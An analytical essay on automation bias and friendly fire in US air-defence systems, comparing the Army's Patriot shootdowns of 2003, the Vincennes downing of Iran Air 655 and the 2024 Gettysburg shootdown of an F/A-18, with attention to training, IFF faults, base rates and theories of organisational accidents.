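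Drills work well for teaching crews to set up a launcher, because the steps come in a fixed order and an instructor can time them, but they work poorly for teaching crews to decide whether a track is really a missile, because the evidence differs every time. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that trainees could meet the standard for each task without knowing how to fight an air battle. Crews nonetheless qualified for duty by passing the drills.

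The British board added that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. Such training would have implicitly taught crews to trust the system's hostile label. If the label is correct in every exercise, a crew that pauses to check it loses time and never finds a mistake, so after enough repetitions crews come to see checking as hesitation.

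Training was also short. Hawley and colleagues estimated that an American officer could qualify to control a battery's engagements after about eight months of Patriot training, and an enlisted assistant after about nine. More than half of the enlisted course covered maintenance. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, and an American air traffic controller 28 to 40. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in teaching, because the Israeli figure includes long periods of service in a unit and time as a sergeant. Still, the Israeli officer spent those months around the equipment before taking charge of live engagements.

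Many American officers did not stay long enough to make up the difference on the job. Hawley found that routine personnel practices moved people on before they became proficient and tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion posts. Suppose each officer spends two years with a unit and qualifies after eight months. If arrivals are evenly spread, its qualified officers will have been qualified for an average of only eight months.

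In these conditions, "trusting the system without question" reflected the job as the Army taught it more than a personal failing. The full phrase in Hawley's 2007 report also includes reacting quickly and engaging early. The British board uses almost identical words, but this may not be independent confirmation. The phrase may have a single origin, because the British and American investigators shared information and Hawley's team read the American boards' reports.

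It is harder to establish what the crews themselves believed. Hawley and colleagues point out that operators had to use the system they were given, so trust could affect only the decisions they still controlled, such as whether to wait, ask for more information or abort a missile in flight. Nobody appears to have measured the crews' trust before the war. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss and asked for Hawley's study, wrote of "absolute trust in automation", but he was inferring it from what crews had done. Central Command's finding that operators grew "increasingly confident" before the F/A-18 launch is the most direct evidence that they believed what they saw.

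### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, though dividing the two figures gives roughly 4,600 to 1. With so many friendly objects for each enemy one, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous.

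If the system recognised all nine missiles but mistook one friendly sortie in every 1,000 for a missile, it would produce 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so only 18% of its hostile labels would be correct. Cutting the error rate to one in 10,000 would leave about four false alarms, and nearly a third of the labels would still be wrong. Getting false labels down to one in 100 would require an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties.

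Now suppose an enemy fires 200 missiles while friendly aircraft fly 500 sorties. At the original error rate of one in 1,000, the crew should expect an average of about 0.5 false alarms, and well over 99% of hostile labels would be correct. Automatic mode would make sense in that battle, and the Defense Science Board thought Patriot's design and training would suit heavy missile attacks. The same machine and crew deserved much less trust in Iraq, because so few of the objects in the sky were hostile.

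Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. Those two shootdowns were also 18% of its 11 engagements. Defenders of the system could accurately quote the first figure and critics the second. Neither is its true error rate, because crews may have caught other mistakes before firing, and several batteries could observe the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of such observations.

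The physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that, with Iraq's air force grounded, there was never a reason to fire at an aircraft. But Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, and the crews thought they were firing at missiles. His argument applies better to the Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile. Aircraft usually launch these missiles, so with no Iraqi aircraft flying, the crew had strong reason to doubt that one was approaching. The crew's training did not encourage this reasoning, and a battery with poor communications may not have known that Iraq's aircraft were grounded.

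A human should not necessarily have had to consent to every engagement. A single missed missile killed 28 people in 1991, while the two shootdowns in 2003 killed three, and all nine missiles in 2003 were heading for areas that Patriot was defending. A commander might accept several false alarms to stop one of them. But the 2002 default was not based on weighing those risks for a particular war. It meant that a setting suited to a heavy attack was used in a war with nine engagements in a month.

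Published counts vary, mostly because they count different things. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine successful intercepts out of nine, while the Defense Science Board was sure of eight and thought the ninth probable. Hawley's total of 11 adds the two friendly aircraft. He once described all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, which can't be right because the crew mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports six more Iraqi missiles that Patriot did not engage because of where they were going to land. Some sources count three friendly-fire incidents instead of two. In the third, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. That incident does not belong in the 18% because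 the pilot, not Patriot, made the error.

### Trust among the other causes

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was the failure of encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF), which exercises had exposed many times. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The second was the lack of a shared air picture, which left a battery "very much alone". The third was the automatic operating protocol, along with training to trust the software.

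A working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado regardless of how much the Patriot crew trusted its system. Trust mattered because the other safeguards had failed. With no reply and poor communications, the crew had little with which to judge the symbol on the screen except its own sense of how often such symbols were wrong, and the Army had given it almost nothing on which to base that sense.

*Machine Failing*, which treats the 2003 shootdowns as one of its cases, places the cause earlier, in how armed forces buy and develop software. It argues that better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the 1991 failure at Dhahran, because that failure came from a disconnect between users and contractors. This is a fair objection to explaining every Patriot accident by the attitudes of its crews, but a weaker one to organisational explanations in general, since deciding whose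 experience reaches the programmers is also an organisational matter. Hawley himself complains that by the time the Army tests a system with real crews, it is usually too late to change the design.

Hawley had opposed automatic mode since before 1984, warned about it in 1992, and then led the study that attributed the shootdowns largely to undisciplined automation and misplaced trust. He reports with some satisfaction that a member of the Army's investigating team told him his old paper had predicted everything. This history may have made him quicker to notice evidence that he was right than evidence about IFF. But he also had access to classified reports and long experience with the system, which few other critics could match. The best reason to believe his central claim is that others reached it before his team reported in October 2004. The British published their summary that May, and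 the Defense Science Board's task force finished in June.

### Repairs after the war

The Army board's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director seems not to have been followed. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18 shootdown. It had already found no negligence in the Tornado case, where the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). White's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. The board had argued that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, but Hawley called this argument hindsight bias.

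The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements in wartime, acted faster. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that approval, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". The Air Force had almost eliminated reliance on the system without trying to change what crews believed. Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign, and Iraq happened to launch none that it would have had to stop. If one had hit another barracks, people would probably remember the restriction very differently. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

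The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing and surprising scenarios. The Army added satellite radio at battalion level and improved the software that classifies and identifies objects. It also tried moving engagement decisions from two people in a battery's van to a larger team at the battalion, which would have a better picture of the airspace. When it tested these changes in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent", partly because the unit in the test had completed its training events without reaching the required performance. The request to release the new software nevertheless left out most of the human problems.

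In a training experiment, Hawley's team and the air defence school gave a Patriot unit structured practice under expert instructors, with good results. According to Hawley's account in Armed Forces Journal, units then became able to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important. Equipment is easy to budget for, whereas the teaching method would have required expert instructors and more of the crews' time.

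By 2017 Hawley thought the most important improvement was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. Instructors had added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to question the system's identification of a target. But the courses were not much longer, most changes were additions to old curricula, and crews still moved on before becoming fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that crews had learned to recognise the accidents of 2003 without becoming much better at recognising new ones.

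Later reforms are harder to trace. The Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to evolve into a better-connected successor by about 2015, but the Army was still operating Patriot when Hawley wrote. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, records another operational test of Patriot software from May 2012 to January 2013. Kahn and colleagues, writing in 2024, still cite the 2002 manual as the Army's guidance and mention no replacement. The Army may have lengthened its courses or postings since 2017. Such a change would have worked if crews now catch a false missile track that nobody has warned them about.

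## Aegis and Patriot compared

The Patriot shootdowns alone are not enough to tell whether automated air defence leads any crew to trust it too much, or whether the Army's rules and training were responsible, so it helps to compare Patriot with a similar system in another service, the US Navy's Aegis. Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Like Patriot, it can find an aircraft or missile, classify it and fire at it without further human action. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army organised itself to favour the system's decisions, while the Navy favoured people's. Even so, in 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

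Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, writes that the Pentagon considered a single system for the Army and Navy in the late 1960s but decided that a fully shared system was impractical. The two services then developed separate machines, each with its own training and rules for use.

### Programmed rules and modes

On Aegis ships, "doctrine" means both official guidance on how to fight and the rules that the crew programs into the combat system. Each rule is an if-then statement about a contact's position, course, speed, altitude or reply to a friend-or-foe (IFF) query. For example, a rule might make the computer label as hostile any aircraft within 30 miles that is heading for the ship at over 500 knots and gives no friendly reply. Crews write these rules before a deployment, using intelligence about likely threats, and are supposed to revise them when the ship moves to another region.

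Kahn and colleagues match the programmed rules to Patriot's modes roughly as follows:

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a contact by hand | Operators judge its movement, IFF reply and electronic emissions | The same |
| Identifying it automatically | Separate rules send IFF queries, assign identities and remove false contacts, in any combination | A single automatic identification mode |
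| Preparing to fire | Rules pick out threats and alert operators, who decide whether to engage | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Firing automatically | Rules engage contacts that meet set conditions unless someone stops them | Automatic engagement mode |

A Patriot crew chooses a mode, while an Aegis crew can also specify the circumstances in which each automatic function operates. This should make it easier for an Aegis crew to trust the system for one task and not another, but only if the crew understands how the rules combine. Operators told Montgomery, a Navy commander, that they often did not understand this. They also knew that weather and nearby coastlines can make the radar miss real contacts or show false ones, so they were reluctant to let the system fire by itself. Montgomery names only one interviewee, a former air-defence instructor, so it is unclear how common this distrust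 is.

Aegis ships also have a Fire Inhibit Switch, a key-operated control that disables the vertical missile launchers. The captain can turn it off to prevent an automatic launch, regardless of what the programmed rules allow or what the crew thinks of them.

### Crews, manuals and responsibility

An Aegis air engagement involves several qualified officers and enlisted sailors, who can identify a contact manually even while the system is doing so automatically. In a Patriot battery, two people in a van have made the engagement decisions. A larger team has more chances to catch a mistake, but information has to pass through more people before it reaches whoever decides.

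Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual as evidence that the Navy teaches scepticism. The manual warns sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that gives no reply. If time is short and no correct reply comes, sailors must assume that the contact is an enemy. A sailor who followed this advice would doubt the equipment but still treat the lack of a correct reply as grounds for firing. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from the accident rather than what that crew had learned. The Army manual that made automatic engagement the default, by contrast, came out before the 2003 shootdowns.

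According to the same Navy manual, trainees' duties are many and require total commitment. Kahn and colleagues read this as making the operators responsible, but many military manuals contain similar exhortations. Montgomery's interviews are better evidence. The operators regarded the decision to use lethal force as part of command, and normally as the captain's to make. By contrast, Montgomery reports that the Army gave Patriot to junior personnel with limited experience.

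### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry into the shootdown. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his findings, along with comments from his superiors. It is unusually informative because the ship's computers had recorded what the system detected and what most operators did at their consoles.

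On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighter jets. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", apparently following a standing instruction, so the aircraft was marked as suspect before anyone had studied its behaviour.

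The airliner was transmitting a civilian IFF code, and the ship's main system recorded no other code from it. But the identification supervisor also had a separate control box for IFF queries, on which he saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The box kept querying whatever distance the operator had last set, even as the selected aircraft moved, and Fogarty found that the supervisor had left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced an F-14, and someone tagged the contact as one on a large screen in front of the captain.

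Captain Will Rogers told his superior he intended to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft did not turn away. When it reached that distance, he held off, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. One officer stood up and told him it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. Meanwhile, the crew kept sending radio warnings, and the lack of a reply made the aircraft seem more threatening.

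In the last minute or so, an enlisted sailor who coordinated tactical information reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was in fact still climbing. The inquiry compared the recorded altitudes with what members of the crew later recalled:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | Altitude that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 | 11,000 feet | 11,000 or 7,700 feet |
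| 10, at launch | 12,950 feet | 10,000, 7,800, or 6,000 to 7,000 feet |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

People may have been remembering some of the figures in the last column from after the missiles hit. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the wreckage, which was falling through that altitude 33 seconds after impact. The tactical coordinator's reports of a descent are harder to explain this way, because he began making them before the launch.

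### Expectation, stress and trust in colleagues

The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a naval battle in April. After an Iraqi aircraft hit another American ship, USS Stark, in 1987, the Navy had changed its rules of engagement to make clear that a captain need not wait for an enemy to fire first. These rules made a captain more willing to shoot, whether or not he trusted Aegis.

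They were also under severe stress. One of the ship's guns jammed, and Rogers's crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and equipment to the floor. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft, while he was also directing the fight against the boats. A psychiatrist and a physiologist advised Fogarty that the tactical coordinator may have unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator may simply have misread falling distances as falling altitudes, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Stress would make such a mistake more likely, and the expectation of an attack would make people less likely to question it.

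Kahn and colleagues describe the case as one of bias against automation and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments on the inquiry that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The system supplied the correct altitude and IFF code, and people had to interpret them.

There is also little sign that the crew distrusted the system. Nobody seems to have looked at the correct altitude and decided that the radar was wrong. The crew relied heavily on a machine when they accepted the military code, although they attached it to the wrong aircraft. Rogers's senior air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but passed on the report of a descent without checking it. He testified that the data did not mean anything to him because he "reacted to people"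 he considered reliable. Rogers relied on his adviser and did not usually read his own console, because he thought his operators were better trained to do so.

This helps to explain how a service that favours human judgement can fail. When a captain decides from what others read on the screens, good data help him only if they are reported accurately. Each person on the Vincennes could reasonably trust the next, since nobody can check every report in a battle, but several people repeating one mistaken report can sound like several sources. Crowe noted that three others had supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but that it was unclear whether they had reached it independently. Matching reports from two Patriot batteries may have misled a command post in a similar way in 2003.

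Rogers had also weakened one of the checks when he moved his best air-defence officer to a post advising him on the whole force during operations in the Gulf. An inexperienced officer took over coordinating the ship's own air defence. Fogarty concluded that the tactical coordinator saw the new man as a weak leader and began to take the lead himself. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the change had removed a second check on the reports.

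The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe considered this unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Rogers had almost no time left. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, before the reports Crist cited, but then chose to wait. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's data.

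Montgomery suggests that relying on the machine might have saved the passengers. This is plausible if the crew had relied on Aegis to read the altitude correctly, but less so if they had let it decide when to fire. Depending on the conditions the crew had programmed, Aegis could also have fired automatically at a fast aircraft that was heading for the ship and gave no military reply.

Considering the usual air traffic more carefully might also have helped. The Gulf region had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, and ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. American ships had challenged only seven Iranian F-14s between mid-June and 2 July. On an ordinary day, an unidentified aircraft leaving that airport was therefore probably an airliner, although a naval battle made a fighter more likely than usual. The aircraft's failure to answer warnings was also weak evidence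 that it was hostile. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the civilian emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. American ships had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, only two of them to commercial aircraft, so the Navy had little experience of how airliners responded.

The crew's mistaken account might have stood without the recordings. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had at first told the public the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. The data showed it climbing inside the corridor. After Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered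 it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci also promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The Army and Navy may have placed responsibility differently before their accidents, but neither disciplined the people involved afterwards.

### How far the comparison goes

The Army and Navy differed in too many ways besides culture for this comparison to show that the Army's culture caused too much trust in Patriot or that the Navy's caused too little use of Aegis. Patriot crews in 2003 were watching mainly for fast ballistic missiles during an invasion. The Vincennes was protecting shipping in waters full of civilian traffic, in a war the United States had not formally joined. A mistaken shot from a cruiser can also start an international crisis, which gives the Navy a reason to reserve the decision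 for a captain even if it trusts the machine completely. Montgomery mentions several of these differences, including the wider range of threats an Aegis ship faces.

The evidence about the two organisations is also thin. Kahn and colleagues rely mostly on manuals and accident reports, which don't show how often Aegis crews corrected the machine or it corrected them. In the published inquiry, the section on the programmed rules in force on the Vincennes is blank. Kahn and colleagues make the more modest claim that organisations can use similar technology very differently and still have accidents, and two cases are enough to establish that.

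The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, offers a closer comparison. It was tracking the same airliner with an older radar, and its captain, David Carlson, judged the airliner no threat. Carlson and Rogers served in the same navy under the same tensions, so a general Navy attitude to machines cannot explain why they disagreed. But the airliner was not heading for the Sides, and the Sides was not fighting gunboats, so Carlson's decision was easier. For Patriot, we would learn more about the organisation by comparing American crews with Israeli ones, who trained for much longer on a similar machine, than by comparing them with sailors.

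### Ding's argument about software

*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, blames both the Patriot accidents and the Vincennes shootdown on how armed forces buy and develop software, through decisions that officials and contractors made years before anyone used the systems. The armed forces have typically bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which a contractor receives written requirements, designs the program, builds it and then tests it. The people who will operate it have little say until the end.

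According to Ding, this makes accidents more likely in several ways. Designers who rarely meet operators produce confusing displays and fail to anticipate how crews will use the system, as when a Patriot battery ran its computer for too long in 1991. Even when testing reveals a problem, the contractor may be too far into development to fix it. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

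His best evidence on the Vincennes comes from Matt Jaffe, who worked in the 1970s for RCA, the main Aegis contractor, and had served on ships with earlier systems. Jaffe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without this, operators had to work it out themselves from altitudes shown at different moments. His managers refused, for some good reasons, including limited space on the display, the danger of overloading operators and doubts about whether the radar could measure the change accurately. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe thought the main problem was that RCA heard mostly from senior officers who had not operated such systems. By his account, the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

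After the shootdown, Crowe recommended examining a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Jaffe had wanted something similar more than a decade earlier. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on those screens too, and a change to make the IFF control follow the selected aircraft. Ding notes that the report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. So the report examined the design, but not how the Navy and its contractor had arrived at it.

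Ding also cites an audit of Aegis testing by the General Accounting Office, which published its findings three weeks after the shootdown. The auditors had finished their interviews in March 1988, so hindsight could not have influenced what people told them. They found that crews in tests could often guess when and from which direction a simulated attack would come. Such tests could show that the system tracked targets well, but not how a crew would interpret an ambiguous contact during a gunfight.

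Jaffe's indicator would probably have helped, but its absence doesn't explain everything. Anyone who checked the console at launch would have seen an altitude of nearly 13,000 feet. Even without arithmetic, that number should have cast doubt on a report that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet.

Another explanation concerns the track number that the computers gave the airliner. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted 4131, the number the Sides was using. In a 1992 thesis, Kristen Dotterway proposed that 4474 then passed to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have been shown an aircraft that really was descending. The thesis looks to organisational and contextual factors as an alternative to studies that concentrate on stress, according to its abstract in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*.

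Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in track numbers, but he addressed only whether two aircraft had shared the number 4131. His own timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was then at 11,900 feet, so the operator could not have got a figure of 7,800 from this check. Dotterway's explanation remains possible. If correct, it would strengthen Ding's case, because the software could have warned operators when it changed a track number.

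Ding finds a similar pattern in two more cases. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering and propellers. The designers had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's human factors specialists, and crews later said they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. He contrasts this with the Air Force software team Kessel Run, whose program scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the program had trouble handling the number of flights, the developers talked to its users and fixed it within 12 hours.

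Kessel Run is a weak test of the theory, as Ding partly acknowledges. The evacuation lasted 17 days, and a scheduling program does not decide whether an aircraft is hostile. A larger problem is that Ding's other three cases all ended in accidents. If most American military software came from a waterfall process, that process also produced systems that operated for decades without a disaster. It may still have made accidents more likely, but it can't explain why the Vincennes fired and other Aegis ships did not. It also can't easily explain why Army and Navy crews made such different mistakes, because contractors developed both systems in much the same way.

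### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Ding presents his account as an alternative to two older theories. One is normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that systems will sometimes fail, however well people run them, if their parts interact in ways that people can't fully foresee and events follow one another so quickly that there is little time to step in. Fast-moving events require central control, but unfamiliar problems require the people on the spot to have freedom to act, and an organisation can't fully provide both. In 1979, for example, American warning computers reported a major Soviet attack after training data entered the live system just as a circuit failed at a ground station.

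Researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts were more optimistic. They studied organisations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents, including the Navy's aircraft carriers. These high-reliability organisations learn from small failures, give authority over a problem to whoever knows most about it, and allow experienced operators to depart from procedure when safety requires it.

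Each theory fits part of the Vincennes story. A military code from the ground, a late airliner and a gun battle coincided within seven minutes, which is consistent with normal accident theory. The crew also fell short of high reliability. An officer who suspected the aircraft was an airliner got little more than a raised hand in response, and an inexperienced man held a key post. Ding also cites a Newsweek report that the officer directing the ship's weapons disliked computers and used his screen for sticky notes, but argues that even a well-trained crew might have struggled with such displays.

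All three theories are easy to apply after an accident. An investigator can always find a lapse in training to support high reliability theory, or an unlucky combination of events to support normal accident theory. Ding proposes a useful test, which is to look for known faults that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex and could not have been overcome by training. The IFF control nearly meets this test, because designers could have made it follow the aircraft. But the supervisor could also have moved it by hand, and a better-trained one might have remembered to. Ding also suggests that poor development may produce complex systems and unreliable crews. This is reasonable, but it lets him count evidence for the other two theories as evidence for his own.

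Comparisons that change one thing at a time would better distinguish the theories. If crews with the same software but different training made very different numbers of mistakes, that would support the high-reliability view. If equally trained crews made far fewer mistakes after operators helped redesign the display, that would support Ding. If neither change made much difference, and accidents still arose from new combinations of small faults, Perrow's pessimism would look justified.

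Shootdowns are too rare for such comparisons, but misread altitudes may be common enough. Aegis ships can record what the system detected, so during exercises the Navy could compare every altitude a sailor reports aloud with the recorded one. It could then see whether better training or a better display made these errors rarer.

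## The cruiser Gettysburg and friendly fire since 2024

Thirty-six years after the Vincennes, another Aegis crew mistook harmless aircraft for attackers. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile brought down the first jet, whose two crew members had ejected just in time. Another narrowly missed the second jet.

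The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the carrier's group, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and of cohesion across the group. It does not list equipment, although investigators found that the cruiser's identification systems had been failing for weeks.

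### From detection to cease-fire

The Truman's group had been in the Red Sea for a week when it launched its first strike on the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and the group spent hours defending itself against drones and cruise missiles. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air and missile defence.

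Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026) takes a timeline from the Navy's report, and Air Force Times adds details of the final minutes. The times are in UTC, three hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft automatically share their positions. It returns just after 21:00. |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft lands. Defensive fighters, refuelling aircraft and an E-2D radar plane are still flying. |
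| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming contacts. |
| 23:24 | Gettysburg announces by radio that it is engaging the first. |
| 23:24–23:26 | The cruiser launches two missiles, about 40 seconds apart. The group's military lawyer notices friendly symbols on a contact marked as a missile. Someone radios "Stop shooting at us." |
| To about 23:30 | The officer watching the battle for the group's admiral gives no order to stop firing. |

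The first Super Hornet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five nautical miles behind it. Gettysburg's screens showed both as "unknown", and the team in the combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights the ship, took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. A jet coming in to land on a carrier follows roughly the same path as a missile aimed at the ship, and the team thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The captain and two of his officers took part in the decision to fire, which they regarded as self-defence.

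The first jet's crew assumed the missile was chasing a drone until the missile turned towards them. The second crew accelerated, saw the missile's motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as it passed one or two plane lengths behind. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Nobody warned a helicopter crew approaching the cruiser's deck, and the first launch dazzled their night-vision goggles.

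### Faults that had become routine

Gettysburg could recognise a friendly aircraft by sending an IFF query, reading the position that the aircraft broadcast on Link 16, or using the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar data from ships and aircraft into one picture. Shukla writes that all three had problems that were already known when the cruiser deployed. Gettysburg was the first ship to emerge from a controversial modernisation programme, according to American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025).

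In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 IFF faults a day. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the symptoms investigators listed, including outdated IFF information on the display, missing encrypted replies and replies that did not match the CEC picture. IFF failed five more times in the last five hours before the shootdown. Each time, the crew reset it without reporting the failure to the group, whose standing orders called for "fully operable IFF systems" on every American unit.

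Shukla calls this a direct violation of those orders, but he also quotes a Navy definition that may help explain it. A reportable "casualty" is a fault that the crew can't correct within 48 hours and that affects the ship's main mission. A fault that disappears after a reset doesn't clearly qualify, even if it comes back an hour later. It is unknown whether anyone on Gettysburg reasoned this way, but the definition is poorly suited to intermittent faults.

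An intermittent fault can be more dangerous than a permanent one. If IFF had not worked all week, the crew would have had to identify aircraft in other ways. Because it usually worked, they had reason to keep using it, and the lack of a reply became hard to interpret. Suppose nine out of ten contacts approaching the ship are friendly aircraft and the tenth is a missile, which never replies. If IFF misses 1% of friendly aircraft, about 92% of the contacts that give no reply are missiles. If it misses 20%, only about 36% are. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator needs to know how often IFF is failing.

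The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new team was unaware of the IFF malfunction. People who work with an unreliable system learn when to doubt it and whom to ask instead, but the previous shift seems not to have passed that knowledge on. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

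The E-2D's radar was also malfunctioning, and Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so its helicopter could land. The ship restored coverage only shortly before the launches.

### Forceful backup

In the US Navy, forceful backup means that anyone who sees a mistake, including a superior's, is expected to say so and persist until someone acts on it. It is meant to counteract the deference that a hierarchy encourages. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide this backup, although the Navy had trained and certified them to do so.

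Nobody on Gettysburg is publicly known to have told the captain not to fire. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that at least one person on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to be heard through the noise. He also writes that an operator on the cruiser had earlier received a valid IFF reply from the jet. Another operator recognised the jet's radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system.

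Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and doesn't name his sources, so these details are less certain than the official findings. If the last detail is right, the sailor did pass on what he knew, but he relied on the computer to deliver the message when he needed to shout it.

The finding that people had enough time is a little surprising, since only a minute or two passed between detection and the first launch. The investigators may have been counting the earlier part of the flight home, when people on the carrier knew where the jets were. They also found that the group's admiral should have stopped the second shot, which came about 40 seconds after the first. He would have had to understand what had happened and get an order through almost immediately.

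The group operated under "command by negation", in which subordinate commanders act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. This saves time when missiles are coming, but a superior who says nothing has in effect agreed. Shukla argues that this arrangement suits a force whose systems are all working, and that the group should have tightened control once IFF and Link 16 became unreliable. Nobody had reported the last five failures to the group's staff, so they could hardly have tightened control in response to those. But they had less excuse for overlooking the longer-running problems, since Business Insider reports that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's links with other units early in the deployment.

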